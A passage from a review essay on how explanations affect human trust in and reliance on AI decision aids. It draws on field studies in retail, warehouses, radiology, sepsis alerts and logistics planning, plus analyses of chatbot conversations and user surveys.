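A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a standardized mean difference of 0.41, more than four times the performance gain of 0.09. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies and explanations did not cause all of the correlation. But the experiments with clinicians show a similar gap, as trust and confidence rose significantly while accuracy improved very little.

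One possibility is that explanations raise trust scores on questionnaires but barely change what people decide. Pharmer and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which people who trusted automation more did not reliably depend on it more. When the automation's reliability changed, trust also changed more than twice as strongly as dependence did. In their own study, in which students steered simulated ships, Pharmer and colleagues found only fairly low correlations between trust and following advice.

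Alternatively, explanations may lead people to follow more advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. The transparency analysis by Sargent and colleagues found both greater dependence on automation and better performance. If the AI is usually right, following it more often would improve average performance even if people also followed more of its wrong advice.

Telling these possibilities apart requires separate averages for how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Apparently no meta-analysis has yet pooled the effect of explanations on either rate, on the sense of agency, or on how closely people's confidence in particular decisions matches how often those decisions were right. Haag lists confidence, trust calibration, mental effort, decision time and long-term learning among the outcomes that an analysis of accuracy leaves out.

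Overreliance is hard to measure across studies partly because most papers report only each group's average accuracy. An analyst needs a record of every decision, showing what the AI advised, whether that advice was right and what the participant chose. Berger and colleagues ask researchers to publish such records and note that few do.

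## Field studies and surveys of people who work with AI

In a laboratory or online study, a wrong answer usually costs a participant at most a small bonus. At work, a bad decision can leave a shop without stock or delay a patient's treatment, and people may use the same system for years. Field researchers have less control, since they often don't know which advice was right and the groups they compare usually differ in more than one way. But they can observe how much explanations matter to people who can also judge a system by its record, its test results and their colleagues' opinion of it.

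### A readable algorithm that staff overruled

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large fashion company. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. The company's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. They received recommendations from an interpretable algorithm for half of these decisions and from an uninterpretable one for the other half.

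| | Readable algorithm | Opaque algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Weighted average of past sales | Machine learning that looks for patterns |
| Data | Sales in the last three weeks | The last 16 weeks, plus promotions, holidays and other information |
| Could allocators question its reasoning? | Yes | No |
| Acceptance | Lower | Higher |

Allocators accepted more of the opaque algorithm's recommendations than the readable one's and made better decisions with it, even where the two algorithms performed about equally well. When allocators overruled the readable algorithm in those situations, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue. Following the opaque algorithm more often therefore improved results on average.

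DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the allocation decisions. When the readable algorithm recommended something surprising, allocators tried to work out why. They often came up with a story that connected the sales figures to the recommendation, then overruled the algorithm because of it. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting" because the allocators believed they understood a complex process better than they did.

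Suppose a store sold 6, 6 and 12 handbags in the last three weeks, and the algorithm weights those weeks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It predicts 1.2 + 1.8 + 6 = 9 sales for next week. An allocator who can see the formula may notice that the 12 raised the total, decide that a tour group must have bought the extra bags, and send only 6. If demand has really grown, the store runs out. Understanding the arithmetic can easily make the allocator too confident in the guess about the tour group.

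Allocators couldn't troubleshoot the opaque algorithm like this, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it, which seems to have reassured them when they were unsure. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to both factors together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of opacity from that of colleagues' involvement. That would take four versions, a readable and an opaque algorithm each with and without colleagues' involvement. The readable algorithm also ignored promotions and holidays, so an allocator stocking stores for a holiday weekend had a sensible reason to doubt it.

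Colleagues' involvement gives allocators good reason to be confident in an algorithm if those colleagues would have rejected a poor one. If the company consulted them only for appearances, allocators might trust a bad algorithm just as much. Their confidence would then not meet Jacovi et al.'s criterion for warranted trust, because it would not depend on how good the algorithm was.

The result concerns a model that people could read, and explanations added to an opaque model might work differently. It agrees with the apartment-price experiments, where reading the model also did not help people decide when to overrule it. In those experiments, seeing a short formula did not make people follow it more closely and made them worse at noticing its large mistakes.

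### Why staff overrule good advice

In field experiments at the online retailer Zalando, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that blocking people's changes to an algorithm's prices increased profits on average. The changes did the most harm where the researchers had predicted bad results and less harm where the predictions were more favorable, so blocking every change would be a crude solution. A second experiment extended the test to 650,000 products in eight countries.

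Staff may also overrule an algorithm because they are pursuing a different goal. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers at the clothing chain Zara, who could accept or override recommended prices. The managers paid more attention to inventory and sales than to revenue, so the researchers tried to make revenue more prominent. An article in IESE Insight reports that managers at a consumer electronics firm overrode more than 80 per cent of a similar system's recommendations. It advises designers to make the logic behind recommendations clear, especially when they depart from an established rule of thumb. Designers have reason to test that advice before following it, because allocators in the Tapestry study tried to troubleshoot the recommendations that surprised them.

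Changing a system's recommendations can lead workers to follow them more often, even without any explanation. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a study in Alibaba's warehouses, where software tells workers which box to use for each order. Researchers identified orders for which workers had more than a 50 per cent chance of overruling the software, and modified those recommendations. Workers departed from the recommendations 19.3 per cent less often, and packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. The shorter packing time matters more than the rise in agreement, because recommending what people would have done anyway would always increase agreement.

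### Radiologists facing unexplained results

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months in three radiology departments of a large US hospital. They observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. Each department used a neural network that had performed well in published tests but gave no reasons for its results. Radiologists formed their own opinion before they looked at the AI's result.

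| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan with many layers and settings | Mammograms | One X-ray of a child's hand |
| AI output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes around suspected cancers | An age, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| Uncertainty before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Lower |
| Regularly used the AI's result | Yes | No | No |

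In all three departments, the AI disagreed with the radiologist in most cases, and radiologists became less certain because they couldn't tell why. Those diagnosing lung cancer then zoomed in on the marked area, scrolled through the neighbouring layers, changed the contrast and looked at older scans to investigate. One radiologist checked three marks he had not expected, accepted two and rejected the third. Another found that two marks were pieces of bone. By the end, these radiologists felt more certain than they had before using the AI, even when they overruled it.

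This confidence came from the scan, not from an explanation by the AI. By looking at the scan, a radiologist could usually determine whether a mark was a nodule. The circle showed the radiologist where to look, much like the route drawn through a maze, though with less certainty. Experience also mattered, and one radiologist said she always wanted to go back to the tool because it occasionally picks up "something real".

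Lung radiologists also became more confident when the AI agreed with them, although it again gave no reasons. How much agreement should raise their confidence depends on how often the AI agrees with them when they are wrong. For example, a radiologist who sees no nodules might be right 90 per cent of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Because the AI marks many harmless spots, it might mark nothing in only 40 per cent of the scans where the radiologist is right, and in 10 per cent of those where the radiologist has missed a nodule. When the AI marks nothing, the odds should then rise to 36 to 1, or about 97 per cent. But if the AI also overlooks nodules hidden behind the ribs, and marks nothing in 40 per cent of the scans with a missed nodule, its agreement should not raise confidence at all.

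Breast radiologists mostly glanced at the areas the AI marked and dismissed them. Each radiologist typically evaluated over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each. Mammograms often showed conflicting signs about whether an abnormality was cancer, so a second look was less likely to settle a disagreement. Years of false alarms had also convinced the radiologists that checking was a waste of time. One said the marked tissue "looks just like the tissue over here, which is perfectly normal".

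The children's radiologists had been eager to use the bone-age tool, whose results matched specialists' judgements of normal or abnormal in over 95 per cent of published test cases. In practice, the exact ages it gave often differed from the radiologists' own estimates, and they couldn't tell which bones it had used. One radiologist asked whether there was any way to find out, since she would disagree with a result based on the wrist. An explanation might have helped her, because she already knew how she would use it.

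Lebovitz and colleagues could not determine which department made the best use of AI, because the hospital lacked full information on patient outcomes. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore their tool. The departments also differed in their images, workload and type of diagnosis, so the comparison can't establish why the lung radiologists engaged with theirs. But it does show that experts can work closely with an AI that doesn't explain its results if they have the means and the time to check them.

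How radiologists should use AI is still unresolved. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard describes radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and Eric Topol recommend giving AI systems and radiologists clearly separate roles.

### A sepsis alert with explanations that few had time to use

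Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a US hospital who had used an AI system called TREWS for at least six months. TREWS warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is dangerous to treat late. Unlike the radiologists' tools, it explained its alerts by listing the measurements behind each one and starring the most important. The developers identified the most important measurements by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changed.

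The clinicians had little time to explore this feature. None fully understood how the system worked, and some wrongly believed it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had. They did not think understanding the reasoning behind a particular alert would change their decisions.

The clinicians trusted the system for other reasons. They had watched it deal with different kinds of patients and found it more reliable than the old alert. Colleagues and heads of department recommended it. Some clinicians wanted to know which patients the developers had tested it on and whether those patients resembled their own. They could also ask the development team questions and request changes.

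Clinicians could check TREWS alerts at the bedside. After early feedback, the developers had changed the system to alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so that clinicians would have something to verify. This meant somewhat less advance warning. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, they mentioned clinical trials, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

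Clinicians could trust TREWS highly without being confident in each alert. Over two years at five hospitals, they evaluated 89 per cent of its 31,591 alerts, and 38 per cent of those evaluated were confirmed cases of sepsis. A clinician who knew only these figures should have thought a new alert more likely to be false than true. It was still worth checking the patient, because missing sepsis is much worse than checking someone who doesn't have it. At other hospitals, fewer than 20 per cent of patients flagged by rules similar to the old alert's had sepsis, so the clinicians' preference for TREWS seems well founded.

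The interviews are also relevant to the agency theory. Clinicians felt they kept control even though they didn't understand the AI's reasoning, because they still made the diagnosis and could dismiss the alert. This fits the view that the sense of control depends mainly on how much control a person keeps. Explanations may strengthen that sense more in systems that act by themselves, where operators make fewer decisions.

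The study has clear limits. The researchers included developers of TREWS, and clinicians who disliked it may have been less willing to be interviewed. People sometimes misjudge what influences them, so a starred measurement could have affected a decision without the clinician remembering it. Several clinicians worried that colleagues would let the tool decide instead of assessing patients themselves, but interviews alone cannot show how often that happened.

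### Years with an AI planner

Trust doesn't always grow steadily with long experience. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts at the transport company DB Schenker who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. They could readily point out its flaws but had come to trust it and relied on it anyway, so their trust looks more informed than blind.

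Frequent attempts to improve the planner disrupted that trust. After each change, the experts had less control over the system and understood it less well. A user who has watched a thousand recommendations from one version knows much less about the next, even if the new version is better on average. Explaining what has changed and when the system will now behave differently might therefore help experienced users more than explaining every recommendation. Researchers rarely test this kind of explanation, because participants in a one-hour experiment never experience an update.

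The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. For instance, an AI planner might find the cheapest set of routes by giving one driver three consecutive exhausting days. A dispatcher who changes this plan does not doubt the calculation, but a study that measured confidence by how often people followed the AI would count the change as distrust. A better explanation of the cost would not change the dispatcher's mind; the planner would need to include drivers' welfare among its goals.

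### How chatbot users respond to answers

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say, while records of conversations show what they did, although only within the chat. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message. The conversations came from services including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and people had either shared them publicly or agreed to donate them. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked.

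A language model sorted these responses into three groups. *Checking* meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" *Challenging* meant disputing the answer or offering a different one. *Accepting* meant carrying on without visibly doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7 per cent of the answers and accepted the rest.

Chatbots often claimed to have support that users could not check. About 32 per cent of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3 per cent included a written web address. The method for detecting these appeals made many mistakes, but after a correction for false matches, appeals to authority still outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

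Biswas and Lin found that users were more likely to check or challenge an answer if it appealed to authority, included a disclaimer or gave a web address. They measured these differences with relative risk ratios. For web addresses, the ratio for checking was 1.73 when they compared answers from the same platform. So if users checked 10 answers without an address for every 70 they accepted, they would check about 17 answers with an address for every 70 they accepted.

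The web addresses may not have caused the extra questions, because a user who already doubted an answer may have asked for a source, received a link and kept arguing. In Kim's experiment, which assigned sources at random, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given sources. Sources may well encourage scrutiny, then, but the chat records can't confirm it.

Expressions of uncertainty were associated with slightly more checking (a ratio of 1.10) and very slightly more challenging (1.04). Written reasoning, the feature most like an explanation, showed no consistent pattern. It was associated more with challenging than with checking in the publicly shared conversations, but more with checking in the donated ones.

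The features of an answer were a poor guide to what the user would do next. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, Biswas and Lin found that these features scored 0.55, and the conversation's topic, purpose and stage scored 0.59. Much of the variation was between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 71 per cent of the answers. Users who had just questioned an answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next one, but most of this difference disappeared when the researchers compared exchanges within the same conversation.

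This suggests that who is asking and what they want to know matter more than whether the answer contains a hedge or a reference. It doesn't show that people were too trusting, because the records don't indicate which answers were right, whether users opened a link, or whether they checked the answer elsewhere.

### What surveys can and cannot show

Since the era of expert systems, people have said in surveys that they want explanations. In 1981, Teach and Shortliffe published a survey of physicians about what they would want from a computer that gave medical advice. The physicians rated the computer's ability to explain its advice as the most important requirement, above never making a mistake. Few physicians had used such a program at the time, so most were describing what they expected to need.

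In recent surveys, users rate AI systems they know. In the South Korean survey, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, each participant chose the system to rate. In standardised units, the association between perceived explainability and users' sense of understanding was 0.349, and the association between that sense of understanding and trust was 0.388. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of 0.14 between explainability and trust. Perceived accuracy had a direct association of 0.492 with trust, more than three times as strong.

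Even the 0.14 may only reflect how much people like a system overall. If general satisfaction correlates at 0.6 with both transparency ratings and trust ratings, and nothing else connects the two, they will correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. That is higher than the pooled correlation of about 0.20, even though making the system more transparent would not increase trust.

Trust could also lead people to see a system as transparent, rather than the other way around. Someone who trusts a navigation app has no reason to question its routes and may call it transparent because they never notice a route they can't explain, while someone who distrusts it looks for reasons, fails to find them and calls it opaque. Surveys that let participants choose the system also tend to miss the ones they distrust, because people tend to stop using those.

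The survey's measure of calibration is also weak because participants judged for themselves whether their trust matched the system's performance. People with more trust reported better calibration (0.631), and people who reported better calibration relied on the system more (0.600). But someone who trusts a bad system completely will probably also believe their trust is justified.

### Stated wishes and actual use

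Before a US health system introduced a sepsis alert, its clinicians told researchers that they wanted to learn how the developers had built the model, which factors went into its predictions and how to respond to an alert (*Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*). Clinicians who already knew something about how such models are made viewed them much more favourably.

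The clinicians who used TREWS had a list of factors for every alert but seldom had time to study it. They were different people in different hospitals, so it is unclear whether the first group would have ignored the list too. The first group's wishes also overlap with what TREWS users valued, which included training sessions, information about testing and a chance to question the developers. The difference may be mainly one of timing. People want to understand a system before they start relying on it, but much of the research on explainable AI concerns explanations they have to read while making a decision.

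Enthusiasm for AI did not predict its use either. Radiologists in all three departments had similar attitudes to AI, but only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly took its results into account. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* attributes many past failures of health technology to a poor fit with the way clinicians work. An explanation cannot fix that poor fit, and may worsen it if it takes time to read.

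People may need the explanations they ask for even if they rarely open them. A clinician who opens the explanation for one alert in fifty might avoid a serious error in that case. The explanation may also help later, when someone has to account for a decision. Interviews about everyday use would easily miss both benefits, because most of them concern trust and adoption rather than particular mistakes.

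A hospital could test this by hiding the starred measurements in a random half of its alerts. Specialists could later review the records, without knowing which version the clinicians had seen, and decide which patients had sepsis. The hospital would then know whether the explanations changed how often clinicians dismissed true alerts or acted on false ones.
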